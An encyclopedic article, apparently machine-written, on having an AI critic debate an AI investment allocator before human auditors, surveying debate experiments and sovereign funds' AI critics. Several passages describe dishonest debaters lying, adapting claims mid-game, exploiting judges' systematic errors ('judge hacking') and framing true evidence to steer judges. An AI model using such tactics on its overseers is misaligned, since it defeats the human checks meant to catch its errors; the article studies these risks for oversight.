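# Structured debate between an AI allocator and an AI critic before human audit panels

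## The allocator, the critic and the audit panel

Structured debate before an audit panel is a proposed way for people to oversee an AI system that invests public or collective money, such as pension savings or a sovereign wealth fund. The investing system, the *allocator*, defends its decisions, and a second AI system, the *critic*, argues against them. A panel of human auditors, who could not judge the investments unaided, reads the exchange and rules. The format comes from AI safety research. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that two AI systems argue in front of a person, so that the person can supervise systems more capable than any human.

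Auditors can ordinarily test an investment decision by following the reasoning behind it or by waiting for the result. An AI allocator can produce more reasoning than auditors can follow. *The Self-Driving Portfolio* (Ang, Azimbayev and Kim, 2026) describes perhaps the closest existing system to such an allocator. In it, 44 specialised AI agents forecast returns for 18 asset classes, build portfolios by 21 competing methods, criticise and vote on one another's proposals, and write a memo for a human board. The agents do in minutes what takes a team days or weeks. All three authors are founders or officers of the firm Altbridge, so their account is not impartial, but they claim little for the system's performance. They say that nobody can cleanly backtest such a system, because its language models have already learned the market history that a backtest would use.

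Waiting for results is of limited help because returns are noisy. In an official evaluation of Norway's sovereign fund, Doskeland and Sjuve (2025) put the average gain from its active decisions since 1998 at 0.27% a year before costs. If, for illustration, the annual gain had a standard deviation of half a percentage point, distinguishing 0.27 from zero at two standard errors would take (2 × 0.5 / 0.27)², or about 14 years, even with every active decision in the fund pooled. A single purchase yields only one noisy outcome. In an earlier review of the same fund, Dahlquist and Ødegaard (2018) warned that four and a half years of data were too few to measure performance with much precision.

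So the auditors have to judge the decision by the case made for it, either before the outcome is known or without relying on it. Part of that work needs no debate. *Auditing AI Investment Recommendations as Executable Actions* (2026) treats the admissibility of a recommendation as separate from its return, and reports that the main failure of frontier models on its tests was computation, which a deterministic check eliminates. Having two AI systems argue about sums that a program can verify would waste the panel's time. Once the sums are right, the panel should judge whether the assumptions hold and whether the evidence is strong enough to justify how much the allocator relies on it.

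### One hearing in outline

The division of powers below is a design and does not describe any fund's practice. The allocator has the whole file, which contains market data, its own models and the fund's mandate. It submits a decision with supporting claims, which it may then defend but not replace. The critic gets the same file and may attack any claim in it or, under some rules, agree. The panel sees what the two systems write and any passages of the file that either system discloses or the panel requests. It can ask questions and it issues a ruling, but it does not pick a better investment.

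Take an invented case. A pension fund's allocator wants to put €400 million into a container terminal.

1. *Filing.* The allocator expects 7.5% a year, against a hurdle rate of 6%. (The hurdle rate is the return an investment must be expected to beat, set by what the money would otherwise earn.) Among its supporting claims is that the terminal's main tenant will renew its lease in 2030.
2. *Critique.* The critic leaves the rest alone and attacks the renewal. The tenant has an option to renew and no duty to, and without the tenant the return falls to 4%.
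3. *Reply.* The allocator answers that the tenant has renewed twice before and that the nearest rival port is full.
4. *Questions.* The panel asks for the lease clause and for the rival port's building plans. The clause reads as the critic said, and the rival port opens a new berth in 2029.
5. *Ruling.* The panel finds that the filing does not support its 7.5% and sends the proposal back.

Nobody on the panel has valued a container terminal. The critic's job was to find the clause and the date that mattered, and the auditors have read only the one clause and one date it picked.

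Researchers have tried most of these moves in experiments, though not with investments. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), people debated questions about a short story that the judge had not read. The judge first wrote down a probability for each answer. The debaters then wrote opening statements without seeing each other's, and afterwards took turns, with at most 750 characters a turn. Up to 250 of those characters could be quotation, which the software highlighted so that the judge knew it was verbatim. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop. An investment hearing differs because the file can't show how the investment will turn out, whereas the story contained the answer to each question.

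### The 2018 proposal

Irving and his co-authors, then at OpenAI, described a game in which two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge then decides who won, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is *zero-sum*, meaning one side gains what the other loses, so neither benefits from covering for its opponent. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a plain-language companion to the paper, compares the two systems to expert witnesses arguing before a jury.

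"AI safety via debate" gives the example of choosing a holiday. Asked for the best destination, Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes two weeks. The exchange continues until one side has no more points that it expects to change the judge's mind. A full justification, covering every consideration for and against every destination, would be an enormous tree of points and counterpoints. The debate follows a single path down that tree, and the path is evidence about the whole tree only if both players chose their moves well.

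All of this rests on the paper's conjecture that "in the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that holds, a system that lies will lose to one that exposes the lie. Irving and colleagues hope that in the game's *Nash equilibria* (the states in which neither player can do better by changing strategy alone), both sides tell the truth as convincingly as they can. They say explicitly that whether the conjecture holds is an empirical question in each setting. For a fund, it probably holds for some claims and fails for others. A false statement about a lease is easy to refute because the critic can cite the lease, but a rosy forecast of freight demand in 2040 is harder to refute because there is no such document to check it against.

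Several conditions of the game bear directly on a hearing about money.

- The judge must be able to trust disclosed evidence. Two debaters cannot usefully argue over whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever reveals the coin, and on the day of the hearing an investment's eventual return is such a coin. What the panel can decide is whether the case was sound on what anyone could have known.
- The debaters must be roughly equal in strength, or the stronger one can tell lies that the weaker cannot refute. In training, two copies of one model meet this condition. A fund that sets a cheap critic against an expensive allocator does not.
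- Neither side has to lie. Each debater picks its own answer, and both may pick the same one. A critic under orders to oppose everything is a departure from the proposal.
- One exposed flaw is enough to win, even if the opponent made other arguments that sounded better.

The experiment in the paper was small. Two programs saw an image of a handwritten digit. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing single pixels to a judge. The judge was an image classifier, not a person, and saw only those pixels. It named the right digit 59.4% of the time with six random pixels, and 88.9% of the time with six pixels chosen by the debaters when the dishonest one had to name its false digit in advance. When the dishonest debater could instead adapt its claim during the game, accuracy fell to 74.4% with six pixels, and from 85.2% to 59.7% with four. Identifying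 digits is very different from managing a portfolio, but the finding gives a reason to hold the allocator to the claims it filed.

### What the complexity result promises

The paper's theoretical case is an analogy with complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the resources needed to solve or check them. The human judge is represented by H, a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question. Working alone, H can answer the questions it can compute for itself, which form the class P. If an AI system gives it a solution to verify, H can settle questions in the class NP, where solutions may be hard to find but are easy to check. With an opponent added, a claim about question q stands if there is some statement x such that, for every reply y, the check H(q, x, y) comes out true,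 written ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y). Every further round adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of rounds may grow with the size of the question, H can settle everything in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Perfect play in a version of Go with a turn limit belongs to that class.

Counting primes shows how the debate works. Alice states how many primes lie below one billion and how many of them lie in the lower half of that range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is wrong too, and Bob says which half. Alice then splits that half and gives counts in the same way. After about 30 splits, they disagree about whether a single number is prime. The judge can settle the dispute by checking that number, despite being unable to count all the primes.

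Irving and colleagues call these arguments "analogies only", and the theorem is far removed from an audit panel because it assumes optimal play on both sides. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) describes the step from PSPACE to human supervision as tempting and argues that any study of the subject should centre on learning. Proving that a winning honest strategy exists does not show that any real system has learned it, including the critic available to a fund.

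The theorem also assumes that the judge's checks are correct. Adding auditors or questions will average out random human errors, but it won't correct a false belief that the auditors share, such as that infrastructure never loses money in a recession. The 2018 paper raises concerns about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one likes its conclusion. A later post from the UK AI Security Institute, *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, adds that people who answer ordinary questions well may still be unsafe judges, because skilled debaters can steer the dispute towards the unusual questions that people get wrong. Winning by exploiting the judge's systematic errors instead of by being right is called *judge hacking*.

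*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) models a human reviewer who sometimes makes honest mistakes when checking a claim, and who rejects the claim as soon as one check fails. More checks make it harder for a false claim to get through, but they also give a true claim more chances to fail, so a panel that demands proof of everything will reject some sound investments. If the reviewer performs each check correctly 95% of the time and the AI system always answers adequately, the paper's theorem guarantees a true claim about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of surviving ten checks.

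*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that a system can frame truthful evidence to steer how people interpret it and how they judge later questions. Auditors who hear from the same allocator every month are exposed to this influence, so a debate that ends in a correct verdict may still bias their later judgments.

### Hearing one side or two

Researchers compare debate with *consultancy*, in which the judge hears and questions one AI system with no opponent. In the version that Michael and colleagues introduced, the consultant argues for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer half the time, and may write twice as much per turn, so that the judge reads as much argument per round as in a debate. Zhang and colleagues point out that ordinary use of an AI system has this structure: one model answers and one person decides whether to believe it. A board that reads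 an allocator's memo and asks it questions is holding a consultancy. (Systems that discuss a question among themselves until they agree, as some trading tools do, are doing neither, since no judge decides between them.)

The coin-flip consultant is a deliberate worst case. A real allocator defends the investment it recommended, and is presumably right more than half the time. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) calls this arrangement *open consultancy* and compares it with *open debate*, where a debater defends its own preferred answer against an opponent. When that debater had chosen correctly, the judges (AI models in this study) did slightly worse than in open consultancy. An opponent can talk a judge out of a right answer, so a critic helps a fund only if it catches enough bad decisions to outweigh the good ones it spoils. That depends on how often the allocator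 errs.

Evidence is mixed on whether an opponent helps judges. In Michael and colleagues' study, when people argued the cases, judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, which have no opponent. There was no such gap when GPT-4 argued them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%.

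### Training a system and reviewing its decisions

The 2018 proposal uses debate to train AI systems. The judge's verdicts serve as rewards, and over many games the systems should learn that honesty wins. After training, the system can answer directly, without a debate. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, extend the idea so that debates continue while the system is in use and its developers keep retraining it on the results. They restrict their argument to settings where a few bad decisions between retrainings can do only small damage, and they do not believe that anyone can yet make a strong safety argument this way.

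An audit panel mainly reviews particular decisions, proposed or already made, by a system that somebody else has finished training. Much of the theory of debate does not apply in this setting. The allocator has not been taught that lying loses, so the panel cannot assume it is honest, and a single illiquid purchase may be too large to meet the small-damage condition. The critic may still show the auditors a flaw they would have missed.

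If the panel's rulings are used only for review and not as training rewards, the allocator does not learn this panel's weak spots from them. Before retraining its allocator on the rulings, a fund should know how often its panel is wrong and in which direction. Even without that retraining, the allocator could do harm, because most language models have already learned from human approval. Michael and colleagues note that such training rewards merely sounding truthful wherever the people grading cannot tell the difference.

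Sovereign funds already use AI to argue against proposals. At Mubadala in Abu Dhabi, an AI member of the investment committee presents the case for not investing, according to The National's *How an AI bot changed the way Mubadala invests* (2026). Singapore's GIC has a chatbot that asks deal teams hard questions but doesn't judge deals, according to Bloomberg's *Sovereign Fund GIC Uses AI ‘Devil’s Advocate’ for Dealmaking*. In both cases people prepare the proposal and the AI challenges it. Reuters' *Norway wealth fund moves towards some AI-driven decisions* (2026) reports that Norway's fund expects to let AI agents make some limited decisions eventually but said it was not doing so yet. In the system that Ang and colleagues built, AI critics do challenge AI proposals, but they argue among themselves, and the board receives a memo summarising the dissent. No fund appears to have announced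 a procedure for an AI critic to face an AI allocator in front of human auditors.

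## What experiments show about judges who hear a debate

A fund that adds a critic pays for a second AI system and takes up more of its auditors' time. That is worth doing only if auditors who hear both sides rule more accurately than auditors who hear the allocator alone. Researchers test this on questions whose answers they already know, usually with two options, so guessing scores 50%. They compare the judge's accuracy after a debate with the judge's accuracy either unaided or after a consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer, usually chosen at random. Beating the unaided judge is the harder test, because debate can beat that kind of consultancy just by misleading the judge less.

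### Texts that the judge could not read

In the first experiments with people, in 2022, Parrish and colleagues had people argue over hard reading-comprehension questions, with one turn each in one experiment and two turns in another. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* reports that neither format significantly improved the judges' accuracy.

Michael and colleagues, who found the 84% to 74% gap in favour of debate, used longer exchanges and stronger debaters. Julian Michael says in his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* that they hired about half of New York University's debating team. The stories were 5,000 to 8,000 words long. Judges were also better *calibrated* after debates, meaning that the probabilities they gave more closely matched how often they were right.

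Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with more persuasive LLMs leads to more truthful answers*, used language models as debaters and again found that human judges did better with debate than with consultancy. Their most encouraging result for anyone planning to use strong systems, as *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes it, was that the judge found the truth more often as the debaters got better at winning. In consultancy, the judge found the truth less often as the consultants got better at winning, but Michael warns that the AI judge in that comparison was far too easy to exploit, since it sided with the lone consultant about 90% of the time. He and colleagues later trained a better calibrated judge, and accuracy still rose with the debaters' strength.

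None of these judges could read the story, which favours debate. A debater can show the judge the decisive sentence by quoting it, and because software confirms the quotation, the judge needs no expertise to rely on it. Two debaters searching the story for evidence on opposite sides should also find more of what matters than one consultant, who has an incentive to leave out passages that weaken its case. So part of debate's gain comes from better retrieval of evidence, which a judge who had already read the story would not need. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, draw the same conclusion from the earlier studies, in which debate's advantage weakened once the judge could see the passage.

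In the container terminal case, finding the lease clause was retrieval of this kind. Deciding whether the allocator's forecast is reasonable once everyone has read the clause is a different task, and experiments with hidden text provide less evidence about it.

### Tasks with nothing hidden

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* tested how much of the gain remains when the judge has the same information as the debaters. It covered nine tasks with 128 questions each. In some, which were reading tasks, only the debaters could see the article. The others involved mathematics, programming, logic, general knowledge or images, and the debaters' only advantage in these was greater ability. The debaters were Gemini Pro 1.5, and the judges were either the same model or one of three weaker ones.

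Judges did better with debate than with consultancy on every task. They did clearly better with debate than unaided only where the article was hidden from them, and even then they did no better than judges who could read the article. On the other tasks, debate offered a small advantage over judging unaided, or none. The researchers concede that consultancy is probably a weak baseline.

The results for open consultancy, where the AI system defends its own choice, are more relevant to a fund. The judge was just as convinced by a consultant that had chosen wrongly as by one that had chosen rightly, so the judge's approval did not indicate whether the answer was true. In open debate, where an opponent argues against the system's choice, judges became much better at spotting wrong choices and slightly worse at accepting right ones. This is a better argument for a critic than the overall accuracy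 figures, since an audit is meant to find the allocator's wrong decisions.

All the judges were AI models. The researchers suspect that training had prepared them much more for answering questions than for weighing arguments, so human judges might do better.

### People who start out wrong

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tested human and AI judges, hid no information from them, and recorded what each judge believed before the debate. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of 100 points about ten scientific and technological developments, in three turns of at most 100 words each. The researchers recruited non-experts online as the human judges and told them not to look anything up. In the main comparison, each human judge read one debate.

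The way the researchers handled prior beliefs explains the odd starting figure of 41.3%. Each participant first chose between a true and a false general statement, such as whether or not people have managed to build reliable supersonic aircraft. The participant then chose between two specific statements. In one case the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that it funded exploratory research and found the idea unworkable. The researchers wrote each false specific statement to fit the false general view. They also kept roughly equal numbers of people with right and wrong general views, discarding some responses at random where necessary. Without this balance, a well-informed sample could make debate look good. The balance also lets researchers see how many people debate corrects and how many it misleads.

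The study collected 507 human judgments across five experiments, but its headline figure comes from only 92 of them. Of those 92 people, 38 (41.3%) chose the true specific statement before the debate and 53 (57.6%) chose it afterward. Nineteen people switched from false to true and four from true to false. The improvement is statistically significant, but 53 is only seven more than the 46 expected by chance. A rough 95% interval around 57.6% runs from 47% to 68%, so these judges may still have been no better than chance after the debate. Most of the improvement came from people with the wrong general view, whose accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4%. Accuracy among people with the right view rose from 61.7% to 70.2%, and neither group's change is significant by itself.

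Another 80 people questioned a consultant. Their accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, while their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a scale of 100. Confidence rose less among people who heard debates, from 58 to 68. A board that hears only its allocator could likewise become more confident without becoming more accurate.

However, the two groups were not well matched. The consultancy group started ten points higher, partly because 60% of its members held the right general view, against 51% in the debate group. Comparing people with the same general view is fairer. Among those who held the right view, final accuracy was 70.2% after debate and 58.3% after consultancy. Among those who held the wrong view, it was 44.4% after debate and 34.4% after consultancy. Each subgroup had fewer than 50 people, so chance could account for either difference.

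Judges' confidence after a debate did somewhat predict whether they were right. Judges were right 61.3% of the time overall and 74.0% of the time when they put their confidence at 75 or more. These figures come from a larger pool that included people from the study's group experiments, using the judgments they made before discussing anything with one another.

Debates affected the AI judges differently. Without any instruction about what to believe, GPT-5.2 rose from 84.8% to 90.4% after debates, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9% (a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance), and Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of these models already knew most of the answers. The researchers suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge new information, and less when the judge has to revise an existing belief. A fund therefore cannot assume that an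 AI stand-in for its panel will react to debates as the panel would.

The task also differs from an audit in a way that may make debate look more effective than it would be in one. The researchers required the debater with the false statement to stay consistent with the false general view. In the aviation case, it argued that nobody can ban something that doesn't functionally exist. An allocator's mistake would more likely be a growth rate that is slightly too high, which is harder to dismiss. No domain experts checked the statements either.

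Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *AI debate aids assessment of controversial claims*, tested debate on COVID-19 and climate change, topics on which many more people have firm opinions than on the history of supersonic aviation. They sorted judges into those with mainstream views and those with sceptical ones. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, debate beat consultancy on these topics too, though people gained less from it. Strong opinions may be the reason, but Rahman's judges also started with higher accuracy and so had less room to improve. Auditors who have spent years with the same asset classes will probably be more like Rahman's judges than like people who have never thought about the question.

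### A proposer, a critic and a visible answer

Most of the debates described so far required one side to defend a false answer. Elasky and colleagues dropped that rule, and their set-up is the closest match to an allocator and a critic. A *proposer* writes an answer and argues for it. A critic reads the answer and says whether it agrees and why. A weaker AI model, which sees both the task and the answer, then judges whether the answer is correct. Elasky and colleagues compared this set-up with open consultancy, using the same proposer and the same answer.

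The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems, where a correct program must pass hidden tests, and 120 visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark, where the answer must match a hidden grid exactly. The study scores judges by *macro-F1*. A judge's F1 for the verdict "correct" is the harmonic mean of the share of the judge's "correct" verdicts that were right and the share of correct answers that the judge identified. F1 for "incorrect" is calculated the same way, and macro-F1 is the average of the two. If 74% of answers are correct, a judge who approves everything is right 74% of the time but has a macro-F1 of only about 0.43. Macro-F1 therefore suits a fund, where most proposals are presumably sound and approving everything would look deceptively accurate.

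The researchers tested five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge. In the table, "B" stands for billions of parameters, a rough measure of a model's size. The last column shows the share of correct verdicts in which the judge had done its own checking.

| Proposer and critic / judge | Task | Macro-F1 gain over consultancy | Wrong answers endorsed, as % of all cases (consultancy → debate) | Judge checked for itself (consultancy → debate) |
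|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points | 16.0 → 8.7 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 18.3 → 8.3 | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 27.7 → 18.5 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 points | 13.5 → 13.5 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points | 13.3 → 14.9 | 67% → 53% |

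Debate helped the first three pairings and had no detectable effect on the other two, although the study could have missed a gain smaller than three to five points there. It helped mostly by stopping judges from endorsing wrong answers. The larger Qwen model got about 26% of the programming problems wrong. Its judge endorsed roughly 61% of those wrong answers after a consultancy and 33% after a debate, and rejected about 5% of the right answers in both cases.

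Nobody has shown that such rates carry over to a fund. If they did, and the allocator were wrong in ten of every 100 proposals, the panel would approve three of the bad ones with a critic and six without. With the critic, it would also reject about four of the 90 good ones, so about four of its roughly 11 rejections would be mistakes. With a better allocator, a larger share of the rejections would be mistakes, because there would be fewer bad proposals to catch and more good ones to reject by accident.

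Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement. In the three pairings where debate helped, judges who saw the full exchange and judges who saw only the answer and the critic's opening gave the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases. Further speeches made no measurable difference to accuracy, and with the Opus models they raised the cost from about $0.76 to $1.55 a puzzle. The gain also doesn't seem to come from simply giving the judge more to read. On the programming problems, the researchers tried replacing the single consultant with two independent ones, each defending its own answer. This made no significant difference with the larger Qwen judge and made the smallest judge's verdicts worse.

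A fund might therefore begin with a single written critique and add replies only if its own tests justify them. The judge in the study had everything it needed to check the critic, but an investment critic may overlook a fact deep in the file that the allocator knows, which is a reason to keep at least one reply.

### Usable advantage

Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps only when the critic provides a *usable advantage*, which would explain why it helped some pairings and not others. The critic must tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge can from the answer alone, and the judge must check what the critic says instead of treating it as testimony to summarise.

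In one of their programming tasks, the program had to build a tree (a branching diagram) with n points and a specified total for the sizes of its branches, or report that no such tree exists. The proposer's program set the lowest possible total too low. Without a critic, the judge checked the examples from the problem statement and one trivial case, found no fault and approved the program. In the debate, the critic argued that the total can never be less than 2n − 1. The judge worked out that limit for itself, created an input that neither side had tried, found that the program failed on it, and rejected the answer.

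With gpt-oss, the judge failed to use a valid objection from the critic. A program printed 4 for an input of 0, when it should have printed 1. The critic raised this input but misreported the program's output. In a table of checks, the judge wrongly claimed that the code had a special rule for 0, and it approved the program with 99% confidence. A fund could easily mistake such a table for evidence that the judge had checked the program carefully.

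In the two pairings where debate failed, the critic classified answers about as accurately as the judge did alone. The critic was slightly less accurate than the judge for gpt-oss and 0.7 points more accurate in the smaller Qwen pairing, so the judge had little to gain from listening. The failures can't be explained by whether models were better at checking answers than at producing them, because they were in all five pairings. The models solved 60% to 74% of the problems and scored 76% to 91% when checking solutions.

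In the successful pairings, judges who saw the critique scored within three points of the critic's own macro-F1. A fund's panel that follows its critic will therefore be about as good as the critic and share many of its errors. In the experiments, the critics' errors were mostly missed flaws, with critics wrongly endorsing the proposer in 7% to 20% of all cases. False objections were rare on the puzzles, at under 2%, but reached 3% to 11% on the programming problems, often because the critic had traced the code incorrectly. A wrong trace looks convincing to a judge who is not running the program, and a wrong cash-flow recalculation would probably look just as convincing to an auditor without the spreadsheet.

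The advantage of debate also depends on the judge. When the researchers replaced the 35B Qwen judge with the 122B model, macro-F1 after consultancy rose from 0.69 to 0.81, while macro-F1 after debate stayed at about 0.84, so the benefit of debate shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3. Giving the original judge simpler instructions cut the benefit to 7.3 points, again because the judge did better without a critic. The 7.3-point figure is the safer estimate for this pairing. A judge can also be too weak to benefit, as the smallest Qwen judge may have been. Debate may work best when the debaters are moderately more capable than the judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports the same pattern in its own results but describes this interpretation as tentative.

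Elasky and colleagues tested only five pairings, and they describe usable advantage as a hypothesis that fits their experiments. The two parts of the condition held together in three pairings and failed together in two, so the data can't show whether either part would be enough alone. Two of the three successes were on the puzzles, which are much harder than the programming problems, so task difficulty may explain some of the pattern. A single AI reviewer, Claude Opus, produced the labels behind the figures on how often judges checked for themselves, and no person has verified those labels.

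### From puzzles to investment files

None of these experiments asked human auditors to rule on investment decisions. Auditors reviewing an AI allocator lack information, because they have not read the whole file, and skill, because they could not value the asset even if they had. The experiments mostly study one of these gaps at a time, and the evidence is much stronger for the lack of information.

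Hidden-text debates resemble a hearing in which the critic finds the lease clause. They helped human judges whether the debaters were people or strong language models, and the mechanism does not require the text to be a short story. A fund can reproduce the conditions by letting both systems quote from the file and having software confirm each quotation. The benefit should be largest for files too long for any auditor to read, provided that they contain the decisive evidence.

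The human evidence that debate helps judges who lack skill is the rise to 57.6%, on factual questions that an encyclopedia could settle. The more detailed results come from AI judges on tasks with exact answers. It is unknown whether an audit panel would check a critic's claims, as the Opus judge did, or merely summarise them, as gpt-oss did. Auditors are trained to ask for evidence, which is a reason for optimism. But they may have less time than the files require, and a rushed auditor who paraphrases the critic loses the benefit of having one. Even a diligent panel has no equivalent of a hidden test to check a long-range forecast.

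Elasky and colleagues advise measuring the critic's advantage on a small sample of cases with known answers before using debate. A fund would do this by recording which files the panel would approve unaided, which the critic would approve, and which were sound. The last is the difficult one to determine, because an investment's return does not settle whether the decision was sound.

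## What adversarial review has done in investment decisions

Some of the missing evidence might come from investing itself. Two sovereign funds have put AI critics in front of their investment committees, and several research groups have tested trading systems in which language models argue about what to buy. There is also older research on people criticising one another's business plans. None of this work tests the panel's central task of ruling between an AI allocator and an AI critic.

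### AI critics at sovereign funds

GIC's "Agentic Devil's Advocate" takes about an hour to review a proposed investment. According to Bloomberg, which reported on a demonstration in July 2025, a user uploads the data and background material and gets back a summary of the key issues with sample questions to ask. GIC's *Investing in Technology* also lists a virtual investment committee member that "evaluates and challenges investment proposals". In an announcement of its long-term returns, GIC described this virtual member as a prototype that draws on the fund's institutional knowledge to challenge assumptions and raise contrarian points. If it can search the files on earlier deals, it may have information that the deal team lacks. GIC appears to have published nothing on how often the tool has changed a decision.

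Mubadala's AI committee member, MAIA, summarises proposals, checks whether valuations are in the right range, and makes the case against investing. Waleed Al Muhairi, the fund's deputy chief executive, told The National in January 2026 that MAIA had made Mubadala a better investor and had "more than earned her keep". He also said that it doesn't get everything right. He gave no example of a deal that MAIA had stopped or improved, so the evidence of benefit is his own assessment.

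Norway's fund has no such critic, but it may be closer to having an AI allocator. About half of its 700 employees write their own AI tools, according to Cyprus Mail, and use them mostly to gather information, such as by monitoring the 7,000 companies the fund invests in. AI also helps decide when to trade, which lowers transaction costs. The fund expects to let agents make limited decisions eventually, but is not doing so yet because the tools still make errors. Its chief executive, Nicolai Tangen, said the benefits of AI so far were "in the billions" of crowns, but did not give specific figures or a period.

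GIC and Mubadala have shown that an AI system can prepare objections within the timetable of a deal and that senior investors are willing to read them. It is unknown whether the investors then make better decisions, because neither fund has reported a comparison with similar proposals that had no AI critic. Committee members could write down a provisional vote before reading the objections, which would show how often the critic changes their minds but not whether their decisions improve.

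Even a proven success at these funds might not carry over to an audit panel. At the funds, people write the proposals, and the committee members are professional investors who could assess a deal without help. One of them would probably notice if MAIA raised a false objection. Auditors who have never valued a container terminal are more likely to accept it.

### Trading systems in which models debate

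The trading experiments provide numbers that the funds do not. In these experiments, several language models discuss a portfolio, and researchers then test it on past prices. Most researchers report a *Sharpe ratio*, the average return above a risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of returns. A higher ratio means more return for the same amount of fluctuation.

"Debate" means something different in this work, because the models are trying to produce one portfolio together. At the asset manager BlackRock, Zhao, Garber and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaAgents*, had one agent study a company's filings, another the news and a third the share price. The agents then took turns talking until they all agreed to buy or sell. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Macro Economists in the Machine*, told one agent to focus on inflation and another to focus on growth, let each revise its recommendation,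 and averaged the results. Pei, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Market Regime Council for Dynamic Credit Assignment in Multi-Agent LLM Decision Systems*, had pairs of specialist agents cross-examine each other and write a joint portfolio. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, let ten copies of one model read one another's portfolios over seven rounds.

Of the five systems, the one in *Multi-Agent Debate for Explainable Trading* (Huang, Alrassan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to having a judge. Its agents propose portfolios, criticise one another's and revise their own, and then a "judge" model merges the final versions into one without having to decide which agent was right. None of the five systems has a judge that must rule for one side, so they can't show whether an outsider who hears both sides can tell a good investment case from a bad one.

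| Study | Test | Compared with | Result for debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 15 technology stocks, four months from February 2024 | All 15 stocks held equally; single agents | Ahead of both when told to be risk-neutral; behind the 15 stocks when told to avoid risk |
| Wang and colleagues | 15 commodity-related funds, 124 weeks from October 2023 to February 2026 | Best single agent | Sharpe ratio of 0.57 for both |
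| Pei and colleagues | 13 cryptocurrencies, 1,037 days from March 2023 to December 2025 | Best single specialist | Sharpe ratios of 1.34, 1.10 and 0.98 for the three pairs, against 1.54 |
| Huang and colleagues | 35 market scenarios of one quarter each, 2021 to 2025 | The available stocks held equally | Beat the equal holding only 33% of the time, with consistently lower Sharpe ratios |
| Okawa | Stock portfolios by ten agents, 50 runs | The same agents with more randomness in their answers | More US stocks and lower returns when there was little randomness |

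AlphaAgents reports the best result for debate, but its test is the weakest. The test covered only four months, during which technology stocks rose strongly. The agents told to avoid risk left out many volatile stocks and so fell behind, whether or not they debated. In the risk-neutral test, one of the two single agents chose the same stocks as the benchmark.

Four months is too short to measure a Sharpe ratio. If returns are independent from week to week, the standard error of a yearly Sharpe ratio is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of years. That is about 1.7 for four months and 0.65 for 124 weeks, which is still more than the 0.57 that debate scored in Wang and colleagues' study. Comparing two similar portfolios is much more precise, because they rise and fall together. Wang and colleagues put the difference between debate and the best single agent at −0.004, with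 a 95% interval from −0.013 to +0.007. Debate added almost nothing in their sample, and the evidence for this is stronger than the evidence that the strategies make money.

The models may also have memorized the test period, and a longer backtest would not fix this. Huang and colleagues warn that their agents may have memorized which stocks did well, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not repeated their test with the dates hidden. Memorization would inflate the returns of both debating and single agents, but it could also distort the comparison between them. An agent that has memorized the winners does best if it keeps its first answer, so debate could look harmful merely because it replaces memorized answers with reasoned ones.

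### What the discussion added

Wang and colleagues describe their debate as an averaging device. Both agents saw the same seven economic indicators, so neither could tell the other a new fact. If their recommendations were far enough apart, each read the other's and could revise its own, for at most two rounds. The program then took the average. Only the revisions could have added anything to averaging, and the debate portfolio's Sharpe ratio was just 0.001 above the mean of the two agents' own ratios. Averaging still has some value for an investor who doesn't know which agent will be right. When the researchers changed the portfolio's risk limits, the ranking of the two single agents reversed, while the debate portfolio's score stayed the same.

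Pei and colleagues gave their agents more information to share. One specialist saw prices, another saw blockchain activity, and the third saw economic news and market sentiment. Working alone, they had Sharpe ratios of 1.54, 1.18 and 0.83. If debate combined two specialists' information, the pair should score higher than the average of their individual ratios. Those averages are about 1.36, 1.19 and 1.01, but each pair scored slightly lower, at 1.34, 1.10 and 0.98.

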